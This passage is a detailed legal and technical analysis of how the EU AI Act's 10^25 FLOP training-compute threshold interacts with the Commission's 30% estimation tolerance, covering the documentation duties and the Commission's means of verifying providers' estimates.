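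A provider can still choose to follow the experts' advice and calculate its compute both ways. If it reports the harmonic mean of the two results, both fall within the 30% margin as long as the higher is no more than 1.6 times the lower. With an ordinary average, the higher can be up to about 1.86 times the lower, because the Commission's margin extends equally far above and below the reported figure.

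## How much room does the tolerance leave near the 10^25 threshold?

In principle, a provider could report just under 10^25 FLOP for a model that took almost 1.3 × 10^25 and still be within the 30% tolerance. The European Commission does not say whether that provider could then skip the notification, so the legal argument below is an inference from the wording of the guidelines and the AI Act. On this reading, the tolerance leaves almost no room for a provider that knows its model is above the threshold, but some room for one that honestly can't tell.

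### The range around the threshold

If a provider's reported estimate E is accurate within the margin, the true total lies between 0.7 × E and 1.3 × E.

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Lowest true total | Highest true total | Side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | Either |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | Either |
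| 9.9 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.29 × 10^25 | Either |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.56 × 10^25 | Either |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

If the true total is within 30% of the reported figure, a model reported below 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 divided by 1.3) is under the threshold, and one reported above 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 divided by 0.7) is over it. A model reported between those figures could be on either side. If a model's true total is exactly 10^25, any estimate in that range is acceptable.

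In the July guidelines, as in the draft, the Commission asks providers to report compute to two significant figures in a notification, so 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 would both appear as 1.0 × 10^25. Article 51(2) applies only to totals greater than 10^25, so a provider should compare its unrounded total with the threshold.

The range doesn't show how likely each value is. The table assumes that the true total follows a bell-shaped distribution centred on the reported figure. It gives the chance that the total exceeds 10^25 for a careful provider, with a standard deviation of 15% of the reported figure, and for a less careful one, with a standard deviation of 30%.

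| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Standard deviation 15% | Standard deviation 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 5% | 20% |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 23% | 36% |
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 36% | 43% |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 47% | 49% |

These chances hold if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. They are probably too low for an estimate from the 6PD formula, because the usual mistakes, such as leaving out attention or generated data, all reduce the result.

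### Does the margin move the legal line?

On the simplest reading of the guidelines, a provider compares its best single estimate with 10^25 and ignores the tolerance, which is how the European Commission describes the decision in paragraph 31. A provider that estimates 1.01 × 10^25 would then have to notify the Commission and one that estimates 9.9 × 10^24 would not, although no estimate made before training is precise enough to distinguish the two models.

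The same paragraph also contains a looser test. A provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. With a best estimate of 9.9 × 10^24, the chance of crossing is close to one half, so it is hard to deny that crossing is reasonably likely. At 8.0 × 10^24, a careful provider could fairly say that it isn't. Erben and colleagues had asked for more clarity on how certain a provider must be, but the Commission did not attach a probability to its phrase, so it is unclear whether estimates around 9 × 10^24 meet the test.

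A more generous reading would let the provider rely on any figure within 30% of the truth. The text gives this reading some support. Paragraph 32 refers to the amount "estimated by the provider that has triggered the requirement to notify", as if the estimate itself were the trigger, and paragraph 123 accepts any estimate within the margin. A provider with a detailed count of 1.25 × 10^25 could then switch to a rougher method that gave 9.7 × 10^24, and not notify. The threshold would in effect be 1.3 × 10^25 for any provider willing to choose a method because it gave a lower figure.

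This reading fits badly with the rest of the guidelines. The estimate must reflect the provider's "best judgement", and a provider that has already counted 1.25 × 10^25 doesn't believe the lower number. The margin is also meant for providers that struggle to get precise figures, which is a different problem from choosing between two existing figures.

A further objection applies whatever the provider believed. Changing the threshold takes a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. If the margin raised the threshold by 30%, the Commission would have changed it through non-binding guidelines, without giving either of them a chance to block the change. A court would probably prefer a reading that avoids this result.

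The remaining possibility is that the 30% margin governs how accurate the estimate must be and does not change the threshold. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, is consistent with this. It applies the 30% to the accuracy of the estimation method and describes the 10^25 threshold without a margin.

The wording of the Act also suggests that an acceptable estimate below 10^25 does not settle whether a model meets the threshold. Article 51(2) refers to the computation used for training, and the two-week deadline in Article 52(1) starts when the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". Neither provision mentions an estimate. The European Commission also expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, which would be pointless if such an estimate were conclusive.

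The three readings give different answers in the cases below.

| Situation | Compare the best estimate | Use any figure within 30% | Margin applies only to the estimate's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed count 1.1 × 10^25, rough method 9.0 × 10^24 | Notify | No notification | Notify |
| Best estimate 9.5 × 10^24, no better data yet | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor, but the duties apply if the true total is over the line |
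| Estimate was 9.5 × 10^24, final logs show 1.05 × 10^25 | Notify on learning this | No notification | Notify, possibly after the deadline has passed |

In the last case, an honest provider could miss the two-week deadline before anyone noticed that the model had crossed the threshold, because the first half of Article 52(1), read strictly, doesn't depend on what the provider knew. The margin doesn't change that deadline, but it could help the provider show that it had taken reasonable care, which might matter for a fine.

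Only the Court of Justice could confirm an interpretation, but the most workable one combines two of these readings. A provider acts on its best estimate, because that is all it has, while the true total determines whether the extra duties apply. This gives the monitoring requirement a purpose, which the generous reading does not.

### How the room shrinks during training

Suppose a provider plans to spend 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^24 on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, for an estimated total of 9.5 × 10^24. It thinks the pre-training figure could be off by 15% and the rest by 50%. If those errors are independent, they combine to about 1.4 × 10^24, or 15% of the total, so the actual total could plausibly fall between 8.1 × 10^24 and 1.09 × 10^25.

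When pre-training ends, the provider has logged 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Only the later stages are still uncertain, so the range for the estimated total narrows to between about 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider has 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP left before the threshold and controls how much of it to use, so it can treat that amount as a budget and stop, or notify the Commission, when it is nearly gone.

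The formal margin is still 30%. For the new estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, that is 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the compute the provider plans to use for all the remaining stages. An error that large would have to come from work the provider had already finished and logged.

Early errors also affect later decisions, because training compute is added up over the model's life. A provider that releases a model at an estimated 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP appears to have 1.0 × 10^24 left for updates. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters, that is enough for about 1.6 trillion more training tokens. But if the original estimate left out more than 10% of the true total, the model was already over the threshold at release.

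### A model that falls on both sides of the line

A hypothetical provider trains a dense language model with 100 billion parameters and a width of 10,240, first on 15 trillion tokens in contexts of 8,192 tokens, then on another 0.5 trillion tokens in contexts of 131,072. Some of the 15 trillion tokens come from a private dataset that the provider made by generating 3 trillion tokens with an earlier model of the same size.

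A quick estimate multiplies 6 by 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider would conclude that its model was 10% below the threshold. The fuller count adds three items.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training, 6PD | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Attention in main pre-training | 6.7% of the line above | 0.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
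| Long-context stage | 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^11, plus 107% for attention | 0.6 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Generating private data | 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |

The attention percentages come from dividing the context length by twelve times the width. A long-context stage and some generated data are ordinary parts of building a language model. Each addition raises the quick estimate by only about 7%, but together they raise it by 20%. The quick estimate is therefore within the 30% tolerance, even though it is below the 10^25 threshold and the full total is above it.

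The fuller count could be too low, because it assumes the software skips attention to later text. If the software doesn't, the total rises to about 1.17 × 10^25. The quick estimate would then fall outside the tolerance too, by a fraction of a percentage point.

The provider could honestly stay under the threshold by training the model on fewer tokens. Each trillion tokens of main pre-training takes 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, including attention, so cutting about 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens would bring the total down to 10^25. If the provider published the generated dataset, it could leave out the compute used to make it, but the total would still be 1.02 × 10^25.

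### Does the tolerance excuse a known omission?

A provider defending the 9.0 × 10^24 figure could point out that the European Commission allows any method accurate to within 30% overall. Paragraph 123 doesn't distinguish between errors the provider knows about and errors it doesn't, so a deliberately crude method seems to qualify if it stays within that margin.

This defence is weak for the generated data and the long-context tokens. The margin in paragraph 123 applies to an estimate of the "relevant amount" of training compute, which includes both items under the Commission's counting rules. A provider that leaves them out has measured a different quantity, even if its measurement is accurate.

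A provider that knows the size of an omission can add it back and get a better estimate, 1.08 × 10^25. It then knows that the model will meet the threshold, and learning this is one of the two events that start the notification period under Article 52(1). Documenting the omission, as the Commission expects, would create a record that the provider knew.

Attention is a harder case because the Commission's test for ignoring it, in footnote 13, is mistaken. This model passes the test easily, even in the long-context stage. A provider that followed the annex exactly would apply 6PD to all 15.5 trillion tokens, add the generated data, and get 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

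Attention adds another 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 9% of the full total. Whether the model exceeds the threshold therefore depends on whether the provider may rely on an incorrect footnote. A small provider with no reason to doubt the footnote has a fair argument that it used its best judgement. A large developer whose own software includes attention when it reports utilisation has a much weaker argument. The stated aim of the test is to ensure that the omitted compute is negligible, and 9% isn't negligible for a model 1% below the threshold.

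The three omissions would have been easier to catch under the April draft, because each lowers the final result by more than 5% and the draft's presumption would not have covered it.

A provider may know that its estimate leaves out some compute without knowing how much. For example, a provider might buy a trillion tokens of private synthetic data from a company that won't disclose the size of the model that generated them. Generating the data took about 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the model has 200 billion active parameters, and about 2 × 10^24 if it has a trillion. The margin is meant for this sort of difficulty, but the provider still has to enter a figure, and zero is a poor choice because the provider knows it is wrong.

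### How many models are near the line?

The best public list of large models, from Epoch AI, runs only to mid-2025 and identifies 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It gives numerical estimates for 25 of them. Six of those estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close enough to the threshold that the 30% margin leaves it unclear whether the models reached it.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
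|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Reported by the developer |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's comparison with GPT-4, adjusted |
| Aramco Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and the price of renting GPUs |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| GLM-4 (0116) | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |

No estimate on the list falls between 1.2 and 1.6 × 10^25. Below the threshold, Epoch AI puts Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24, just inside the tolerance band. It also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, though it can't confidently rule out that they exceed it. Two models from 2026 are also close to the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at 9.7 × 10^24 and the larger Apertus 1.5 model is at about 7.6 × 10^24, and both figures exclude post-training compute.

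Inflection-2.5 shows how judgement can decide a case like this. Its developer said that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That puts Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. But the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25, and Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least that much. The two figures are well within 30% of each other, yet a provider's choice between them would determine whether its model was clearly below the threshold or right on it.

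The count of six is rough, since the estimates behind it are far less precise than the Commission expects from providers. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large would drop from 1.1 × 10^25 to the threshold if renting GPUs had cost 10% more than it assumed. In its wider database, Epoch AI considers even its most reliable class of estimates accurate only to within a factor of three. When developers publish too little, it infers compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, that method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, while the estimate from the model's size and data was just over half that and below the threshold.

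A provider has much better information about its own model than an outsider does. An outsider usually can't show that a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP actually took 1.1 × 10^25 to train, so the provider's honesty about its estimate matters most near the threshold.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If about a quarter of them were within 30% of the threshold, the same share as on Epoch AI's list, the margin would matter for 25 to 75 models. The share will probably be smaller, because the largest models are moving further above the threshold and the rest are spread over a wider range.

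### Two months of growth

Thirty percent is a small difference in compute by the standards of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows by 30% in just under two months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range of four to six times a year gives between about 1.8 and 2.3 months. A developer whose training compute grew at the central rate would cross the entire ambiguous band, from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25, in less than five months.

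Even if the generous reading were correct, it would help a fast-growing company with one model at most, because the company's next model would exceed the threshold under any reading.

The leading developers passed the 10^25 threshold years ago. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold. An estimate for that model could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing its classification. The 30% tolerance matters instead to companies with smaller budgets, including European ones such as Mistral, and to public projects such as Apertus.

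### Is 10^25 itself out of date?

Critics of the threshold mostly think it is too low, and if they are right, a 30% error around it matters little. In July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

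The Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The final regulation did not change the threshold.

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) criticized the threshold in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* as a reflection of the technology of 2023. He expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

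How serious the problem is depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing the thresholds regularly. They advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. By mid-2025, 33 models were already above the 10^25 threshold, more than Erben and colleagues had in mind, although some were old and no longer among the most advanced.

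Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would not solve this for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above that level by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure ranges from 10 in the slow scenario to 80 in the fast one, and the projection leaves out models too little known to count as notable. On the central projection, a 10^26 threshold would be close to covering more than 20 models by the time it took effect. Epoch AI concludes that any rule of this kind must either be workable for many models or have a threshold that rises over time.

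Raising the threshold would also move the ambiguous band up. At 10^26 FLOP, the band would run from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26, and the margin alone would be three times the present threshold. None of the numerical estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list falls inside that range, though Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, comes close. The change would relieve small providers, but better-funded companies would then face the question of how to count attention and generated data.

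Until the threshold changes, a provider whose model is slightly above it would do better to notify the Commission and argue that the model is not among the most advanced than to push its estimate below the threshold. The Commission says that this standard is not a fixed level of capability and expects it to rise over time. The provider of a model trained with 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, about one fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, has a reasonable case if the model's benchmark results don't contradict it.

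The bar is still high, because the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

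## What must a provider write down, and who sees it?

A provider that estimates 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP must send the Commission that figure and explain how it calculated it. If the estimate is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission only expects the provider to keep notes, and people outside the company may never see them. The rules on these records come from the AI Act, the guidelines and a voluntary code of practice.

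| Record | Models covered | Content on training compute | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the estimate (guidelines, paragraph 123) | Any model whose provider estimates compute for one of the thresholds | Method, assumptions, uncertainties | Nobody automatically |
| Notification (Article 52(1); guidelines, paragraph 32) | Models that meet or will meet the 10^25 threshold | Estimate to two significant figures, approach, approximations | The Commission, within two weeks |
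| Technical documentation (Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI) | General-purpose models on the EU market, except some open-source ones | Computational resources used for training | The AI Office, on request |
| Model Documentation Form (Code of Practice) | Models of signatories that choose to use the form | Compute, method, training time and related figures | The AI Office, on request |

Only the notes under paragraph 123 have to cover uncertainty. The European Commission doesn't prescribe a format for them or how long to keep them. In a notification, the provider describes any approximations it made where precise information was missing, but it doesn't have to give a range.

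A notification sent before training contains a forecast, and the guidelines contain no instruction to send a corrected figure afterwards. A provider that contests its classification sends much more information, and the Commission "strongly" advises it to include the model's architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples. For a dense language model, the Commission can use those numbers to apply the 6PD formula itself.

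### What other companies learn

Providers keep one set of documentation for authorities and another for companies that build the model into their own products. The European Commission lists computational resources only in the set for authorities. A bank that modifies someone else's model therefore has no right under these rules to the compute figure it needs to work out whether it becomes a provider.

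According to the FAQ of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a company that can't know or estimate the original model's training compute should use a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

The fallback can be very strict. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the bank's modification takes 4 × 10^22, or 0.4% of that. If the bank knew the original figure, its limit would be 3 × 10^24, and the modification would be far below it. Without the figure, the bank is above the fallback limit and normally counts as a provider.

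### The Model Documentation Form

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes the *Model Documentation Form*, which collects the information required by Annex XI. Signatories may use the form or record the same information in another way. The following entries bear on training compute.

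| Entry | Version for the AI Office | Version for national authorities | For companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Method for measuring or estimating compute | Description | Same description | No |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days, at least one significant figure | One of four ranges, such as 1–3 months | No |
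| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No |
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | Size band | Size band |
| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | Same figure | No |

National authorities learn very little from the compute entry. A provider could enter a total of 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP as 10^24 by dropping the 9.3 or as 10^25 by rounding, and the instructions don't specify which is right.

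The AI Office gets better figures, but it cannot always use them to repeat the provider's calculation. The run of 8,192 H100s for 35 days comes to 286,720 hardware days, which a provider may round to 3 × 10^5. At 40% utilisation, the exact number gives 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the rounded one gives 1.03 × 10^25, so rounding alone would put the model over the threshold. Utilisation also has no separate entry, so the AI Office would have to find it in the description of the method.

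An architecture-based check has similar problems. Providers enter total parameters rather than active ones, and the size of the dataset rather than the number of tokens processed. For the Commission's Model G, a provider could correctly enter 61 billion tokens, even though the model trained on that dataset 164 times.

The compute entry may be lower than the figure that the provider compared with the threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates the parameters as training compute. Suppose a provider uses 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 0.9 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. It compares the total, 9.5 × 10^24, with the threshold, but under that definition it could enter 8.6 × 10^24 in the form. The model would then appear to be 14% below the threshold instead of 5%.

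Signatories complete the documentation by the time they place a model on the market, then update it and keep the old versions until ten years after that date. They commit to protecting it from unintended alterations. When the AI Office requests entries, it must state its legal basis and purpose and request only what is strictly necessary. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office, and everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential.

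### Estimates just below the threshold

If a provider estimates training compute at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 15% margin of error, it keeps that margin in its own files and discloses it only if the AI Office asks. The AI Office may have no reason to ask, because no one has told it that the model is close to the threshold.

Requesting the standard form might not help the AI Office, since the form has no entry for a range. The AI Office would have to ask specifically for the notes behind the estimate. The code allows it to request these as "additional information" if it needs them for its work.

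The Commission could close most of this gap by asking providers to report any estimate whose range includes 10^25. This would probably affect few models, and reporting would not have to trigger the systemic-risk duties. For now, a provider in doubt can contact the AI Office, and the guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training.

### What the open-source exemption removes

If an open-source model is below the threshold and its provider meets the conditions, the provider doesn't have to draw up the technical documentation under Article 53(1)(a) or the documentation for companies building on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, but neither has to include training compute. Only the non-binding expectation in paragraph 123 covers the compute estimate.

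To qualify, the provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence limited to non-commercial use doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The provider also can't charge for access.

Under these conditions, outsiders learn the number of parameters but not necessarily the number of training tokens. The European Commission notes that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. An outsider may therefore be unable to calculate the compute even though the model is free to download.

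The exemption is also circular, because it applies only to models below 10^25 FLOP but frees the provider from the binding duty to document the figure that would show whether the model is below that threshold. If the estimate was too low and the model was above the threshold, the provider was never exempt and should have had the full documentation. A provider of an open model near the threshold would therefore be wise to keep the full documentation anyway.

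### Could the Commission prescribe a method?

Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission set "measurement and calculation methodologies" by delegated act, to make providers' documentation comparable and verifiable. The article refers in particular to points 2(d) and 2(e) of Annex XI, which cover computational resources and energy consumption. If the Commission used this power for training compute, providers could no longer choose their own method and describe it in their documentation.

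As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted or proposed such an act. In the spring, its FAQ still referred providers to the Model Documentation Form "until such a delegated act is adopted".

The preparatory work has concentrated on energy. In November 2024, Euronews quoted Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the AI Office, as saying that a delegated act could include a method for documenting energy use once the method existed. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the Commission then consulted AI developers until 15 May 2026 for the study. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes the result as input for a possible measurement framework under the Act.

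LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from February that listed energy reporting among the "de-prioritised" items and the review of the compute threshold among the priorities. The top priority was a regulation on enforcement procedure, which the Commission adopted in July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

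The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the power in Article 53(5) in place. Either institution can block a delegated act within three months or extend that period by another three. An act that reached them in December 2026 could therefore not enter into force before March 2027 unless both agreed sooner not to object.

Such an act would formally apply only to the documentation under Annex XI. It would not govern how a provider calculates the total it compares with the 10^25 threshold, and it would not cover exempt open-source models. In practice, a provider would find it hard to defend one figure in its documentation and a lower one for the threshold.

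### The Joint Research Centre study's list

Without a prescribed method, the most specific advice on what to record comes from Erben and colleagues. The first annex of their study lists five things that providers should keep and be ready to hand over for verification:

- how they allocated computing capacity, with the cluster's specifications for each training phase;
- utilisation rates, both measured and based on scaling experiments;
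- the estimation method and its assumptions;
- the duration of training;
- the architecture, including parameter counts and which parameters are active.

The first two items would give the AI Office much of what it needs to repeat a hardware-based estimate, and the last would solve the problem with mixture-of-experts models. But the list leaves out the number of training tokens, which the 6PD formula requires, and a range for the result. A useful record therefore has to combine the study's list with the form and paragraph 123.

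### A sample record

The record below is for a hypothetical provider that has booked 8,192 H100s for 35 days and will stop training when the booking ends. The provider writes it before pre-training starts, using the hardware formula. The last column shows where each entry comes from.

| Entry | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 1, two weeks before pre-training | Form |
| Quantity | Cumulative training compute, for comparison with 10^25 FLOP | Paragraph 123 |
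| **Central estimate** | **9.3 × 10^24 FLOP** | Form |
| **Range** | **8.3 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP (one standard deviation either side)** | Paragraph 123 |
| Method | Hardware-based: chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation | Paragraph 123, form, study |
| Chips | 8,192 H100s, all in use throughout | Study |
| Duration | 35 days for pre-training and fine-tuning together; 286,720 hardware days | Form, study |
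| Peak speed | 989 TFLOP/s per chip (BF16, dense matrices) | Paragraph 123 |
| Utilisation | 38% model FLOP utilisation, forecast from a test on 1,024 chips; excludes recomputation | Paragraph 123, study |
| Model | Dense transformer, 100 billion parameters, all active; width 10,240, contexts of 8,192 tokens | Form, study |
| Data | About 14.5 trillion tokens, counting repeats | Form, adapted |
| Left out | Evaluations and red-teaming, on separate chips | Paragraph 123 |
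| Synthetic data | No private synthetic data planned | Paragraph 123 |
| Main sources of error | Utilisation 10%, time in use 5%, number of chips 1%; combined 11% if independent | Paragraph 123 |
| Possible bias | The small test may overstate utilisation; any later training would add to the total | Paragraph 123 |
| Independent check | None yet, because the token forecast and the utilisation forecast come from the same test | Added |
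| Crossing point | Average utilisation of 40.8%, or 37.6 days at 38% | Added |
| Decision | No notification for now; recalculate every week from the logs | Paragraph 31 |

This estimate easily meets the Commission's accuracy standard. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true total has about a 99% chance of being within 30% of the reported figure and about a 25% chance of being above 10^25 FLOP. The provider would have to decide for itself whether a 25% chance makes crossing that threshold "reasonably likely", or ask the AI Office.

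The crossing point is the most useful entry once training begins. If utilisation averages 42% in the first ten days and the provider expects it to stay there, the forecast rises to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then shorten the run or notify the Commission. The record already contains most of the information it would have to send.

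## How can the Commission check an estimate, and what follows if it is wrong?

The Commission can fairly easily detect an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. An error of 20% or 30%, enough to put a model on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP, is much harder to detect because most of the evidence comes from the provider. The legal consequences depend less on the size of the error than on how the provider came to make it.

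### Comparing two estimates

The easiest check is to compare two estimates of the compute, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. Erben and colleagues suggest this comparison, and would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A smaller gap is weak evidence, since estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two.

This check casts doubt on a published compute figure for ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) lists the smallest version with 1.4 billion parameters, 771 billion training tokens and 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. For that size and amount of data, the 6PD formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 165 times less. The published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, and would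 fit if that model went through the data two or three times. If so, the smallest version is well below the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, not above it.

Near 10^25, the comparison is much less useful. A provider that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.5 × 10^25 has understated its compute by a factor of 1.7, which is within the normal disagreement between methods. The AI Office can ask for the inputs to each formula and make a third estimate from electricity use. Suppose each H100 draws one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking. A run that used 6.9 million kilowatt-hours then took about 6.9 million chip-hours, which is the total for 8,192 chips over 35 days. The AI Office could use this figure to catch a provider that had reported half its actual chip-hours, but it would still need the utilisation to calculate the training compute.

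All these comparisons rely on data supplied by the provider. Erben and colleagues concede that the comparisons can't reliably detect fraud, because a provider could falsify its records consistently. To verify an estimate directly, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

### Cloud and data-centre records

Cloud companies record what each customer rents, for billing and performance monitoring. These records could reveal that a provider understated how many chips it used or for how long. Erben and colleagues note that the records give only an upper bound on the size of a training run, because customers also use rented chips for other work.

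An upper bound can still show that a provider stayed below the threshold. Even at the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 10^25 operations take 2.8 million chip-hours, so a company that rented fewer chip-hours and used no other chips can't have reached the threshold in that format. For 8-bit training, the minimum is 1.4 million. The 8,192-chip run used far more chip-hours than either minimum, so the rental records would show only that it could have crossed the threshold.

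A provider could escape this check by splitting its training between several cloud companies. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce EU law abroad. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which providers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. Such proof would be most useful to a provider just below the threshold.

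Some developers may not declare a training run. To find them, the study suggests mapping large clusters from public announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. This map would identify companies able to train a very large model, but it wouldn't measure the compute used in any particular run.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can provide evidence of what the provider believed, which cloud records can't. For example, an engineer might know that the company had counted 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP before it recorded 9.5 × 10^24. The AI Office has launched a confidential reporting tool for people who work with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower protection directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

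Whistleblowers are the Commission's best chance of catching a deliberately low figure, but they are little help with an honest mistake, because nobody inside the company has noticed it.

### Estimates by outsiders

Outsiders have much less information. Epoch AI's estimates are accurate to within a factor of three at best, so if it estimates 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. That range is far wider than the Commission's 30% tolerance allows. At that accuracy, an outside estimate must exceed 3 × 10^25 to rule out a total below the threshold. The range is even wider when the developer discloses little.

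Erben and colleagues suggest inferring compute from benchmark scores to spot-check models that providers place clearly below the threshold. The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, so it can reveal only large discrepancies. The AI Office would have good reason to question a provider that declared 3 × 10^24 if the benchmark estimate was 2 × 10^25. A gap between a declared 9 × 10^24 and an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 could easily be noise, or the developer might have trained its model more efficiently than others.

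### The legal tools

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel providers to answer its questions. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as a sequence of information requests, evaluations and then corrective measures, all enforceable by fines.

| Article | Power | Possible use for a compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
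| 91 | Request documents and information | Obtain chip-hours, utilisation logs, token counts and the notes behind the estimate |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | Check the architecture and number of parameters |
| 93 | Require corrective measures | Make the provider meet its duties or reduce risks; in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Impose fines | Punish a failure to notify or a misleading answer |

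The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission calls its first tool of choice. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

When the European Commission evaluates a model, the implementing regulation it adopted in July lets it demand the weights, the source code and the same access that the provider's employees have. The weights would show the exact number of parameters, but not how many tokens the model processed in training. The regulation lists the infrastructure that hosts the model but not the cluster that trained it. The list is not exhaustive, so it is unclear whether an evaluation could extend to the training logs. The Commission could instead request copies of the logs under Article 91.

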